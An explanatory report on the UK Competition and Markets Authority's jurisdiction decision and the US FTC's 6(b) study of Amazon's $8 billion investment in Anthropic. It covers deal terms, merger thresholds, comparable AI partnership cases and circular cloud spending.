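# The UK and US competition reviews of Amazon's investment in Anthropic

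## The Amazon and Anthropic deal and why competition authorities looked at it

Between September 2023 and November 2024, Amazon agreed to invest $8 billion in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude family of AI models. Under commercial agreements that accompanied the investment, Anthropic made Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), its main supplier of computing power, Amazon gained the right to offer Claude to AWS customers, and the two companies began to work together on chips. The investment and these agreements make up the partnership.

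The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the deal as a possible merger and closed the case in September 2024, finding that the partnership did not qualify for review. It gave its reasons in a seven-page decision, *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its power to demand information from companies, which led to a staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The report covers this partnership and two similar ones, Microsoft's with OpenAI and Google's with Anthropic. Neither authority required Amazon or Anthropic to change anything.

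### The two companies

Anthropic is an AI developer, a company that trains its own large AI models. Dario and Daniela Amodei, siblings who had worked at OpenAI, founded it in 2021, according to ABC News' *Amazon's $4 billion partnership with AI startup Anthropic gets UK competition clearance*. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of US company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Its backers include Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Both are cloud providers, companies that rent out computing power from their data centres.

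An AI developer of this kind needs a lot of money and compute, meaning the chips and data-centre capacity used to train and run models. FTC staff quoted Dario Amodei's April 2024 estimate that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that the cost would rise towards $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Amazon was one of the few companies that could supply both the money and the compute, with capital spending of $30.5 billion in the first half of 2024.

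Amazon has five roles in its dealings with Anthropic, and the competition questions come from the combination. It is an investor, and it supplies compute through AWS, which Anthropic had used since 2021, two years before the investment. Amazon also designs chips, including Trainium for training models and Inferentia for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. The chips are developed by Annapurna Labs, a start-up that Amazon bought in 2015 for a reported $370 million. Amazon does not sell the chips, so a developer that wants Trainium has to rent it from AWS. The FTC staff noted that software for one type of AI chip does not necessarily work with another.

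Amazon's fourth role is as a seller of Claude. Its Bedrock service gives AWS customers access to models from a range of developers, so a bank or a drug company can build on Claude without leaving the cloud provider it already uses. Amazon's fifth role is as a developer of its own models, the Titan family at the time of the UK decision and, by the end of 2024, a newer family called Nova. This role is awkward because a business choosing a model on Bedrock could find Claude offered next to Titan, and Amazon had a stake in both.

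### The terms up to November 2024

Amazon announced the partnership in September 2023 and said it would invest up to $4 billion for a minority stake. It paid $1.25 billion that month and $2.75 billion in March 2024. Each investment was a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares under agreed conditions. The shares would give Amazon a financial interest in Anthropic but no voting rights. The conditions for conversion are not public because the CMA removed confidential passages from its decision at the companies' request.

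On 22 November 2024 the companies announced that Amazon would invest a further $4 billion. Anthropic said this brought the total to $8 billion and that Amazon would remain a minority investor. Amazon had not paid the full amount by the time the reviews ended. Amazon (2025) reported in a quarterly filing that it had put $1.3 billion into a third convertible note in the last quarter of 2024 and would invest the other $2.7 billion by the end of 2025. It had therefore paid about $5.3 billion by the end of 2024. Amazon estimated the fair value of the notes at $13.8 billion on that date. Some of them converted into non-voting preferred stock early in 2025.

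The commercial terms fall under a few headings:

- **Compute.** AWS became Anthropic's primary cloud provider. In 2023 Amazon said that Anthropic planned to run the majority of its workloads on AWS. The arrangement was non-exclusive, so Anthropic could also buy from others. The share it actually bought from AWS in 2023 is among the figures that the CMA removed.
- **Chips.** Anthropic agreed to train and run future models on Trainium and Inferentia and to help develop later generations of both. The November 2024 agreement also made AWS its "primary training partner". Anthropic described its engineers writing low-level code for Trainium and working closely with Annapurna's design team.
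- **Distribution.** Anthropic made a long-term commitment to offer future models on Bedrock, again without exclusivity. Customers could still get Claude from Anthropic directly or through Google's cloud.
- **Licensing.** Amazon could use Claude inside its own products and services, on non-exclusive terms.

In November 2024, Amazon did announce one benefit exclusive to AWS customers. They would get early access to fine-tuning on new Claude models, which means adjusting a model with the customer's own data. This head start is limited, but it gives businesses some reason to choose AWS over another cloud that sells the same model.

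Amazon also obtained rights that its press releases had not mentioned. It may consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues, and may raise concerns about them. The summary version of the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* also lists a right to hear first about any prospective change of control over Anthropic, early enough to make a counteroffer. The CMA deleted the mention of this right from the full text it published three weeks later. The right falls well short of a veto, but it improves Amazon's position against other potential buyers.

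GeekWire reported that Amazon's second $4 billion investment gave it no seat on Anthropic's board or on the trust that helps choose directors, and that the companies did not disclose the size of Amazon's stake.

The CMA examined only the first $4 billion. It issued its decision on 27 September 2024, eight weeks before the companies announced the second $4 billion. The FTC staff counted the full $8 billion, but the companies' submissions ran only to September 2024, so the staff relied on public announcements for the November expansion.

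### Why such a deal is awkward for merger law

Merger control is the power of a public authority to examine a deal that joins two businesses, and to stop or alter it if it would harm competition. In the standard case, one company buys another, the two no longer compete, and the authority asks whether customers will face higher prices or worse products as a result.

Amazon invested in Anthropic without buying the company or gaining voting rights. Anthropic kept its own management, had other investors, and continued to sell Claude through one of Amazon's main cloud rivals. On a narrow view, a merger authority had nothing to review, and Amazon consistently told the CMA that it had not acquired the kind of influence that UK merger law covers.

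An investor can influence a company without voting rights. Suppose Anthropic were planning a product that would take business away from Amazon. Amazon could not vote the plan down, but Anthropic's managers would know that Amazon supplied much of their compute, brought them customers through Bedrock, had the right to raise its concerns with them, and was a likely source of the next few billion dollars. They might drop the plan without anyone at Amazon asking. Or they might go ahead, since Amazon also has reasons to leave the company alone. It earns money when Claude sells well on its cloud, and its notes are worth more if Anthropic thrives. Which is more likely depends on contract terms and on how dependent Anthropic is, and outsiders can see little of either. UK law has a concept for influence short of control, "material influence", but a deal must also meet other tests.

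US law requires companies to notify the authorities of certain large mergers in advance, but many deals fall outside this requirement. An FTC study published in 2021 counted 616 such transactions by Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft over about a decade. In 2025, FTC staff described AI partnerships as possibly a new strategy by large technology firms. They discussed them alongside another recent kind of deal, in which a large company hires a start-up's leading staff and licenses its technology without buying the company. Amazon reportedly made such a deal with the AI start-up Adept in June 2024.

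The UK's CMA was concerned about the pattern of AI deals as much as any single one. In *Opening remarks at the American Bar Association (ABA) Chair’s Showcase*, delivered in Washington on 11 April 2024, its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, told competition lawyers that the authority had found an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving the same six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. She worried that firms with power in existing digital markets could use these links to protect that power or extend it into AI. They might restrict rivals' access to inputs such as compute, or steer customers' choice of model through products those customers already used.

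Cardell said that some arrangements were "quite complex and opaque", and that the CMA might need its merger powers simply to find out what was in them. She said companies might have structured some deals to stay outside the merger rules. But she also said that partnerships could be essential to the success of independent developers, and that each had to be judged on its own facts. Her speech explains why the CMA looked into these partnerships, but is not evidence against Amazon's deal in particular. The CMA's chart of nine parts of the AI supply chain and neighbouring markets showed Amazon in four, Google in eight and Microsoft in seven.

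She based her argument for acting early on experience. Asked whether, in hindsight, competition authorities could have responded faster to the rise of the large digital platforms, she said "almost certainly". Article 19 (2024) and other civil society groups made the same point to the CMA in May 2024, citing Google's search business, where partnerships had helped build a monopoly that would now be difficult and expensive to unwind. The technology industry group CCIA (2024) disagreed, arguing that checking partnerships one by one with merger tools was impractical in a sector that needs so many of them, and that the CMA and FTC already had wider market inquiries under way. It also warned that a regulator could mistakenly obstruct a deal that would have helped Anthropic grow into a stronger competitor.

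Both sides have a point, and they are partly talking about different errors. The market could lose an independent AI developer if authorities wrongly block an investment. But if they wrongly ignore one, the developer could end up independent in name only, and by the time this became obvious it might be too late to do much about it.

### A merger inquiry and a 6(b) study

The two authorities used legal powers with very different consequences. A UK merger inquiry can end with the CMA blocking a deal, unwinding one that has already gone through, or accepting it only with changes. The CMA first gathers information informally, then opens a phase 1 investigation with a fixed deadline, and refers the deal to an in-depth phase 2 investigation if its concerns remain. It can impose these outcomes only if it establishes that the deal is a "relevant merger situation", the legal term for a deal it has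 power to review. The Amazon case ended at this step because the CMA found that the deal did not qualify.

In a 6(b) study, the FTC uses its power under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act to compel companies to answer written questions about their business without accusing them of anything. It can publish some of what it learns, with trade secrets removed, but would have to bring a separate case to block or change a deal. In this study the FTC sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. It asked for the agreements, analyses of competition, and anything the companies had given to other governments. It also asked about the strategic reasoning behind the agreements, their practical effects on matters such as product releases and oversight rights, and the supply of inputs for AI. The staff said their report did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

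The merger inquiry therefore carried more risk for a company, but the 6(b) study was more informative for the public because it was meant to describe how the partnerships worked, while the CMA only had to decide whether it had jurisdiction.

In January 2024, the European Commission said it was examining agreements between large digital companies and AI developers. In February, the French competition authority opened inquiries that covered Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic.

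### Timeline of the two reviews

| Date | Track | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2024 | US | The FTC announces its 6(b) orders to five companies, which have 45 days to respond |
| March 2024 | Deal | Amazon invests $2.75 billion, completing the first $4 billion |
| 8 April 2024 | UK | The CMA sends enquiry letters to Amazon and Anthropic |
| 11 April 2024 | UK | Cardell sets out the CMA's concerns about AI partnerships |
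| 18 April 2024 | UK | Amazon discloses its consultation and other rights to the CMA |
| 24 April 2024 | UK | The CMA invites public comments on the partnership, with a closing date of 9 May |
| 8 August 2024 | UK | The CMA opens phase 1, with a deadline of 4 October |
| September 2024 | US | The five companies finish supplying information to the FTC |
| 27 September 2024 | UK | The CMA decides that the partnership does not qualify for review |
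| 17 October 2024 | UK | The CMA publishes the full text of its decision |
| 22 November 2024 | Deal | Amazon and Anthropic announce a further $4 billion |
| January 2025 | US | FTC staff publish their report |

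## Why the UK authority found it had no power to review the deal

The CMA closed the Amazon case because Anthropic did too little business in the UK. Anthropic's UK sales did not exceed the £70 million limit that applied at the time, and the CMA found no product or service of which the two companies together supplied a quarter. It did not decide whether Amazon had gained influence over Anthropic or assess whether the partnership harmed competition.

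### From the first letter to the decision

Companies do not have to notify the CMA of most mergers, so its mergers intelligence function looks for deals worth investigating. This team picked out the partnership and, as the CMA explained in its decision, saw a "reasonable chance" that the deal would meet the test for an in-depth phase 2 investigation. To meet that test, the CMA must have power over the deal, and the deal must be likely to substantially lessen competition. A "reasonable chance" is a low threshold that only gives the CMA a reason to look into a deal.

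The CMA sent its enquiry letter in April 2024 and then invited public comments. On 3 May Amazon filed a paper arguing that its minority investment was not a merger under UK law. In May the CMA also served Anthropic with notices under section 109 of the Enterprise Act 2002, which require a company to provide information.

After an informal stage lasting four months, the CMA declared on 8 August that it had enough information to begin phase 1, in a notice titled *Amazon.com, Inc's Partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). The legal time limit started on that date. The formal stage took seven weeks and ended on 27 September, a week before the deadline.

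### What counts as a merger

Under section 23 of the Enterprise Act, a completed deal is a relevant merger situation if it meets three conditions:

1. Control: two or more businesses "cease to be distinct", which means that they come under common ownership or control.
2. Size: the deal passes either the turnover test, which looks at the target's UK sales, or the share of supply test, which looks at what the two firms supply between them.
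3. Time: the CMA refers the deal to phase 2 within four months of its completion, or of the CMA learning the material facts if that is later.

Under UK merger law, a company can have control of another with much less than full ownership. The law recognises three levels of control: a controlling interest, de facto control (the ability to determine a company's policy) and material influence (the ability to affect that policy materially). Policy means how the company behaves in its market, including its strategy and commercial aims. The law firm Willkie notes in *Government Proposes Reset of the UK's Competition Regime* (2026) that a stake of 25% or more generally gives material influence, and that a smaller stake can too if it comes with, for example, a board seat. Many other countries' merger rules apply only at a higher level of control, called "decisive influence".

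Amazon had no votes and no board seat, so the CMA could have found material influence only through other parts of the relationship. Its guidance allows it to consider factors such as supply contracts, consultancy and financial dependence, for example where a lender could threaten to withdraw a loan if the company pursued a policy the lender disliked. The CMA may also consider whether a company has become less willing to pursue certain strategies because it expects them to cause conflict with the investor.

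The CMA had explained how cloud contracts can give material influence a few months earlier, in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), its decision on a deal with a French AI developer. A contract to supply compute or to distribute the developer's models can do so if it makes the developer so dependent on the other company that the company can sway its commercial policy. Signs of this include exclusivity that locks the developer in and terms that restrict how it makes money from its technology. In the Amazon decision, the CMA added that rights to consult with and advise management could in principle contribute to material influence.

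These factors could together amount to material influence even if none was decisive alone. For example, a right to raise concerns carries more weight when the investor also supplies much of the company's compute. But the agreements were non-exclusive, and Anthropic also bought compute from Google. Amazon denied having material influence, and the CMA did not rule on the point because the deal did not meet the size thresholds for review either way.

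### Turnover and share of supply

The deal did not meet the turnover test because Anthropic's UK turnover in its last financial year did not exceed £70 million. The CMA redacted the exact UK figure and Anthropic's worldwide turnover, so the public cannot tell how close Anthropic came to the threshold.

The share of supply test gave the CMA much more discretion. A deal meets the test if both firms supply (or both buy) the same kind of goods or services and together account for at least 25% of them in the UK or a substantial part of it. The deal must also increase that share, and lawyers call the increase an increment. The figures below are invented to show how this works.

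| Description of the service | Amazon | Anthropic | Combined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models sold to UK businesses | 4% | 9% | 13% | Fails: below 25% |
| AI models sold to UK businesses through cloud platforms | 12% | 15% | 27% | Passes |
| Computing power rented to UK businesses | 40% | 0% | 40% | Fails: no overlap |

Narrowing the description from all AI models to those sold through cloud platforms changes the result. But no choice of measure changes the result in the last row. Anthropic does not rent out computing power, so the deal adds nothing to Amazon's share of cloud computing, however large that share is.

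The real figures are unknown. Amazon and Anthropic told the CMA that the figures were below 25%. The CMA then tried various descriptions and ways of measuring shares, using information from both companies and third parties, and found no basis on which the deal would meet the test. It did not list the descriptions or give any percentages, and its published reasoning on the test is one paragraph long.

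The trade group CCIA had predicted this result in May 2024. It argued that Amazon and Anthropic overlapped only in developing foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like Claude, and that a 25% share was implausible when the CMA itself had identified over 300 competitors. The number of competitors is weak evidence, since a few firms can dominate a crowded field. But the point about overlap was good, because Amazon's main strength was in cloud computing, where Anthropic was a customer.

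### Why "cleared" is the wrong word

Some news reports treated the decision as an approval. The Jersey Evening Post ran the headline *Competition regulator clears Amazon's partnership with AI firm Anthropic*. PYMNTS's *UK's CMA Decides Amazon-Anthropic Partnership Won't Lessen Competition in AI* went further and credited the CMA with a finding it had not made. Amazon's statement, which the Jersey Evening Post printed, was more accurate because the company welcomed the CMA's decision "acknowledging its lack of jurisdiction".

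The CMA did not clear the partnership, because it did not assess whether the deal would weaken competition between AI developers or between cloud providers. Five months later, in *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), it wrote that a lack of jurisdiction "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise". The Amazon decision contains no such sentence, but the same reasoning applies.

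### The other AI partnership decisions

The CMA decided five cases of this kind between May 2024 and March 2025, and examined the effect on competition in only one.

| Deal | Decision | Where the case ended |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | 17 May 2024 | Control: no material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection | 4 September 2024 | Met all three conditions; the CMA then found no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition |
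| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Size: neither test passed, influence undecided |
| Google and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | Control: no material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Control: material influence since 2019, but no later rise to de facto control |

Microsoft's investment in Mistral was the easiest case. Microsoft had put €15 million into bonds that would convert into less than 1% of the company, and it supplied a modest part of Mistral's compute. Mistral's models were available from several other sellers, including Amazon.

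The closest comparison is Google's investment in Anthropic, which had similar terms: non-voting shares, convertible notes, cloud supply, distribution and consultation rights. According to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the authority first learned of Google's consultation and other special rights on 18 April 2024, through the Amazon inquiry, although the first version of the letter granting them dated from October 2022. This supports Cardell's argument that the CMA sometimes needs its merger powers just to find out what a deal contains.

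The CMA found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Other investors had the same or similar consultation rights, and their interests might differ from Google's. Anthropic appeared to have arranged its supply contracts to avoid depending on one company. The CMA also found a lot of contact between the two firms in internal documents, but most of it was technical, and nothing showed Anthropic deferring to Google.

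Some of the CMA's reasoning in the Google decision would also have helped Amazon, because the two companies were counterweights to each other. But Amazon was Anthropic's primary cloud provider, which strengthens the argument that Anthropic depended on it, and the CMA published no comparable findings from internal documents in Amazon's case. The Google decision therefore makes a finding against Amazon look less likely but does not rule it out.

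The CMA also decided the Amazon and Google cases on different conditions. Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million in both. In the Google case, however, the CMA thought the share of supply test might be met because Gemini and Claude were two of the world's leading models, and it left that question open. There was presumably no similar argument for Amazon's Titan models, which would explain why the CMA could decide the Amazon case on size but not the Google case.

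The OpenAI decision is the best evidence that an investor can have material influence without a board seat. Microsoft had invested over $13 billion but had no right to appoint a director, and its formal rights were mostly the usual protections for a financial investor. The CMA still considered that Microsoft had held material influence since 2019, given its funding, its supply of compute and the close commercial ties between the companies, and Microsoft accepted this. But Microsoft's position was stronger than Amazon's because it had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier of compute and had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology.

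By then the CMA could no longer act on that influence because the time limit had long passed. It had not thought the investment worth investigating in 2019, partly because OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. It could consider only whether Microsoft's influence had since increased to de facto control, in particular through its part in Sam Altman's return as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023. The CMA concluded that it had not, partly because of changes announced in January 2025, thirteen months into the inquiry, that let OpenAI obtain more of its compute elsewhere.

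The CMA found that it could review a different sort of deal, in which Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff in March 2024 and licensed the start-up's technology without buying the company. In *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the CMA held that a team and its know-how can count as a business for merger purposes. Inflection did not meet the turnover test, so the CMA turned to share of supply, which it measured by UK web visits to chatbots in February 2024. Microsoft and Inflection together had 60–70%, of which Inflection's chatbot, Pi, contributed no more than 5%. Microsoft's share included ChatGPT, because the CMA attributed OpenAI's products to Microsoft. Microsoft objected that the people it had hired had no share of supply, since Pi had stayed with Inflection. The CMA rejected this argument, but then found that Pi was too weak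 a competitor for its loss to matter much.

### Is the share of supply test too elastic?

Critics say that cases like Inflection show how far the CMA can stretch the share of supply test. The description of goods or services does not have to match an economic market, and the CMA can measure shares by value, cost, price, quantity, capacity, number of workers or, in the words of the Act, "some other criterion, of whatever nature". The law firm Cleary Gottlieb complained in *CGSH Response to DBT Competition Reform Consultation* that the authority had at times "flexed" its tests to reach deals with minimal connection to the UK. Another firm, CMS, cites the drug maker Roche's purchase of Spark Therapeutics and the travel technology company Sabre's bid for Farelogix as examples in *Wide-ranging changes proposed to the UK mergers and markets regimes*. According to Paul, Weiss' *UK Government Consults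 on Sweeping Reforms to the Mergers and Markets Regimes*, share of supply was the basis for jurisdiction in over three-quarters of phase 1 cases in the preceding three years.

One argument against relying on a fixed turnover limit is that it misses young companies. An AI developer can attract billions of dollars in investment before it sells much in any one country. Inflection's turnover was below the limit, as was Anthropic's when Amazon was investing its first $4 billion, and OpenAI had no UK products on sale when Microsoft first invested. The CMA would have had no power over any of these deals under a turnover test alone, however important the companies later became.

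Both arguments are sound within limits. Businesses can reasonably object to a test whose outcome they cannot predict. But the Amazon case counts against the strongest version of the criticism, because the CMA reported that the deal did not meet the test even though it could choose almost any description and measure.

### How the thresholds have changed

On 1 January 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 changed the size condition. It raised the turnover threshold from £70 million to £100 million. The share of supply test kept its 25% figure, but at least one of the firms must now also have UK turnover above £10 million.

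The Act also added a third way to qualify, usually called the hybrid test. According to Latham & Watkins' *UK Government Consults on Significant Legislative Changes to Merger Control Regime* (2026), it applies to acquirers with UK turnover above £350 million. The acquirer must also have at least 33% of the UK supply of some goods or services, and the target needs only a connection to the UK, such as customers there. The two firms' businesses do not have to overlap. In the invented table above, Amazon's 40% of rented computing power would now meet the 33% requirement.

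In January 2026 the government's consultation, *Refining our competition regime*, proposed narrowing the CMA's discretion by deleting the "whatever nature" wording and limiting the share of supply test to a fixed set of measures. The CMA could still measure an AI developer's share by revenue, but it is less clear whether web visits, as in Inflection, would count as a "quantity". Willkie reports that the government also proposed a closed list of factors for material influence. Cleary Gottlieb thought the proposals did not go far enough. The CMA's response, *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation*, supported "the vast majority" of the package.

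The government then included a Competition Reform Bill in the May 2026 King's Speech, which set out its planned legislation. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead* points out that it did so before publishing a formal response to the consultation. At the end of October 2026, the UK government was still analysing the feedback, and its website attributed the consultation to the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government. The changes to the two tests appear to have still been only proposals then.

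### Could a new Amazon investment qualify?

It could, and size would probably be less of an obstacle than in 2024. Three figures would show whether a new deal met that condition:

- Anthropic's UK turnover in its last financial year, which would have to exceed £100 million for the turnover test.
- Amazon's UK turnover, which would have to exceed £350 million for the hybrid test. This is hardly in doubt for a company with worldwide sales of $575 billion in 2023.
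- Amazon's share of some UK product or service, which would have to reach 33% for the hybrid test. Cloud computing is the obvious candidate, since the CMA provisionally found in January 2025 that AWS was one of the largest providers in the UK.

Whether Amazon controlled Anthropic would be the harder question. To answer it, the CMA would need to know the contract terms, how much of Anthropic's compute and sales depended on AWS, and how far other investors and suppliers offset Amazon's position.

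The OpenAI case suggests that if Amazon already gained material influence through its investments in 2023 and 2024, a new investment would create a relevant merger situation only if it raised Amazon to a higher level of control. It is probably too late to review the original deal. If Amazon did not have material influence, a new investment that gave it that influence could qualify. The CMA's 2024 decision leaves open whether Amazon had material influence.

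## What the US inquiry found in the contracts

The FTC asked the companies directly about influence, a question the CMA had left undecided. Its staff read contracts and internal documents and described the terms in a 40-page report released on 17 January 2025 (FTC, 2025). The report omits most company names, so it is more informative about AI partnerships in general than about Amazon's.

### Why the FTC chose a study

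In the months before the study, FTC staff gathered opinions on cloud computing and AI through a request for comments in March 2023 and a panel in May, but outsiders could not say what was in the contracts. FTC staff wrote that press reports and company announcements also left gaps about the partnerships' effect on the market and what exactly the partners were exchanging. A 6(b) study could fill these gaps. Staff limited it to the three largest partnerships and a short set of questions because the deals were changing quickly.

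When the FTC announced the orders in January 2024, its chair, Lina Khan, said the study would show whether investments by dominant companies "risk distorting innovation and undermining fair competition". The commissioners voted 3–0 to go ahead. Ferguson later dissented in part from the result in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined.

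The FTC may also have had little other information about the deal, because US merger rules probably did not require Amazon to notify the authorities of it.

### Did Amazon have to notify the US authorities?

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires both companies to notify the FTC and the Justice Department before certain large purchases of voting securities or assets. They must then wait, usually for 30 days, while the authorities decide whether to ask for more information. The U.S. Code sets the lowest size threshold at $50 million, adjusted each year for economic growth. Above $200 million, also adjusted, the size of the two companies no longer matters. Amazon's payments of $1.25 billion and $2.75 billion were far above both figures, so the answer depends on what Amazon received for its money:

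1. The Act defines voting securities as those that let the holder vote for directors "at present or upon conversion". A note that can turn only into non-voting shares does not fit this definition, and the Act separately exempts bonds and other debts that are not voting securities.
2. A note that can turn into voting shares does fit the definition. But the FTC can exempt types of deal by regulation, and under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acquisitions of convertible voting securities* an investor can buy such notes without notifying anyone, whatever they cost.
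3. The investor may have to notify the authorities later, when it converts the notes into voting shares. Even then, the Act exempts holdings of up to 10% of the voting securities if the investor bought them solely as an investment.

As the deal was publicly described, Amazon did not get past the first step, because its notes would convert into non-voting shares. Its holding still had this form in 2026, when Fortune (2026) put it at $42.2 billion in convertible notes and $32 billion in non-voting preferred stock.

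Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to list its shares, describes a class of non-voting stock held mainly by strategic business partners. These shares generally become voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Such a sale would not give Amazon any votes, but the buyer might have to notify the authorities.

The public record may not show whether Amazon filed a notification anyway. The U.S. Code bars the authorities from publishing filings, except where they are relevant to legal proceedings, and requires a public notice only when the authorities end the waiting period early. The lack of a notice would therefore not show whether Amazon had filed.

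Large deals fairly often escape the notification rules. Of the 616 unreported deals in the FTC's 2021 study, 94 were above the size threshold. The authorities can still challenge such deals. Under the Act, even if they do not act on a notification, they can bring a case later under other parts of the law. The CMA has much less freedom to challenge deals late, as the four-month limit in the OpenAI case showed.

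### What the FTC asked and how it reported the answers

The FTC sent the same questions to all five companies in the three partnerships. The full text, which FTC staff reprinted in their report, covers five subjects:

1. **The agreements**, including side letters, and every strategic reason that the company had considered for the deal.
2. **Influence** over the partner's decisions on products, prices and staff, along with the subjects and dates of regular meetings and any governance rights such as board seats.
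3. **Analyses for senior management** of how the deal might affect competition, other companies and the company's own market position.
4. **Exclusivity and competition**, with documents going back to January 2022 on privileged access, restrictions on the partner, and the company's willingness to supply cloud services or AI to others.
5. **Other inquiries**, meaning anything the company had given to another government on these matters.

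The US inquiry's questions about influence asked for much of the information the CMA would have needed to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. The answers might have settled the issue, but few are public. The law required staff to protect trade secrets and confidential information, so they combined answers, removed names and blacked out parts of the documents they quoted.

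Most of the US inquiry's findings refer to "at least one" partnership or an unnamed cloud provider. The section headings refer to "the partnerships" as a group, but according to the report, a term may not apply to all three partnerships.

Staff studied three partnerships, including Anthropic's with Amazon and with Google. A term they found in "at least one" partnership may be in neither of Anthropic's. A term they found in "multiple" partnerships must be in at least one of Anthropic's, but that could be the one with Google.

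### Equity, revenue and influence

Staff cited press reports that Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. Press reports also suggested that all three partnerships included revenue sharing, in some cases on the developer's sales through its own API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. Staff confirmed from internal documents that more than one partnership included revenue sharing, but did not publish Amazon's terms. Some of the companies recognised that the cloud provider might eventually buy the developer outright, while others were less keen on the idea. Staff did not identify the companies in either group.

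The UK record helps identify one of the companies behind the US findings on influence. Staff found that at least one partnership let the cloud provider's executives consult with or advise the developer, and the CMA had already disclosed that Amazon had such a right. Staff also found that at least one cloud provider received advance notice of important decisions. This could match Amazon's right to be told about a prospective change of control, but it could equally describe another company. Staff added that the rights varied in how much companies had used them and how much they could affect daily operations.

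The findings on exclusivity are harder to link to Amazon. Its announced terms were non-exclusive, while Microsoft was publicly OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. But more than one of the three partnerships restricted the developer's ability to share benefits with other cloud providers or companies. Two of the three were Anthropic's, with Amazon and Google, so at least one of those had such a restriction.

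A contract can limit how a developer sells its models without being exclusive. One cloud provider described seeking "parity", meaning it would get new models at the same time as a competing sales channel, with the same features and comparable pricing and marketing. In at least one partnership, the developer effectively could not release a new model through its own API before launching it on the partner's cloud. Staff did not say which partnership contained this term. If Anthropic had agreed to it with Amazon, it could still have sold Claude through Google, but it could not have drawn Bedrock customers to its own service by releasing new models there first.

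### Shared technology, staff and data

The partners also exchanged things that would not show up in a count of shares or board seats.

| Resource | What staff attributed to Amazon and Anthropic | What they left anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | No specific discount | Some discounts were much larger than certain publicly advertised ones |
| Models and methods | No specific right of access | Multiple partnerships gave the cloud provider access to core technology, in certain cases with rights to test or commercialise it |
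| Staff | No specific exchange | At least one partnership allowed employees to work inside the partner company |
| Business data | No specific disclosure | At least one cloud provider saw the developer's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends |
| Training data | No specific use | At least one cloud provider had access to the output of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on it |
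| Chips | Anthropic's publicly announced work with AWS on future Trainium chips | At least one cloud provider wanted to make sure that a major developer was not training only on a competitor's chips |

The middle column has gaps because of confidentiality. The gaps do not mean that Amazon's contract lacked these terms. Staff named the two companies when discussing chips because Anthropic had already described that work publicly.

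A large discount does not by itself show that the partners got special treatment. Google, for example, advertised about 56% off certain AI computing services for customers who committed for three years. Staff had not asked what other big customers negotiated in private and could not say whether the partners got a better deal.

The internal documents better explain why a cloud provider would want this access. One company described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. Staff also quoted executives who agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a developer. One company expected a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure" to help it decide what chips and data centres to build. Any of these motives would make sense for a company in Amazon's position, but staff did not connect them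 to Amazon.

### Claude in Amazon's products

Amazon is easiest to recognise in the report's discussion of product integration. Staff cited Amazon's announcement that Claude would be available on Bedrock, and gave the delivery company DoorDash as an example of a business using Bedrock for a voice assistant. They also wrote that an unnamed cloud provider had reportedly put its partner's model into a home voice assistant, and cited a news story about Amazon using Claude to rebuild Alexa.

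The partnerships benefited both sides. Developers wanted to reach cloud providers' existing business customers, and at least one planned to prioritize its partners' platforms over its own direct service when deploying models. Cloud providers wanted the most capable models on their platforms and hoped that a well-known AI developer would attract other customers. One negotiated the right to be called its partner's primary cloud provider, and the source for this was also an Amazon announcement.

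### Circular spending

In all three partnerships, the developer committed to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud, which staff called circular spending. The staff's published figures come from press reports and company announcements, not from the confidential documents.

| Partnership | Investment | Developer's commitment to the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
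| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, excluding any commitment made with the second $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic reportedly committed to spend $4 billion on AWS over five years from September 2023, an average of $800 million a year. This equaled Amazon's entire first investment, so Anthropic would have needed money from customers or other investors to pay for everything else.

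Amazon paid $4 billion for convertible notes and would receive the same amount in AWS revenue as Anthropic bought compute. But these sales would not recover the full investment, because AWS has to pay for chips, buildings and electricity to provide the service. The example below assumes that these costs are 60 cents per dollar of sales and that the notes become worthless. Both assumptions are invented.

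| | Anthropic spends $4 billion on AWS | Anthropic spends $2 billion on AWS | Anthropic buys all its compute elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's investment | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| AWS revenue from Anthropic | $4.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $0 |
| AWS's cost of supplying it | $2.4 billion | $1.2 billion | $0 |
| Amazon's net loss | $2.4 billion | $3.2 billion | $4.0 billion |

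The profit AWS makes on sales under the commitment reduces Amazon's loss if Anthropic does badly. If Anthropic does well, Amazon keeps both that profit and the gain on its notes. In effect, Amazon makes part of its investment by supplying computing power.

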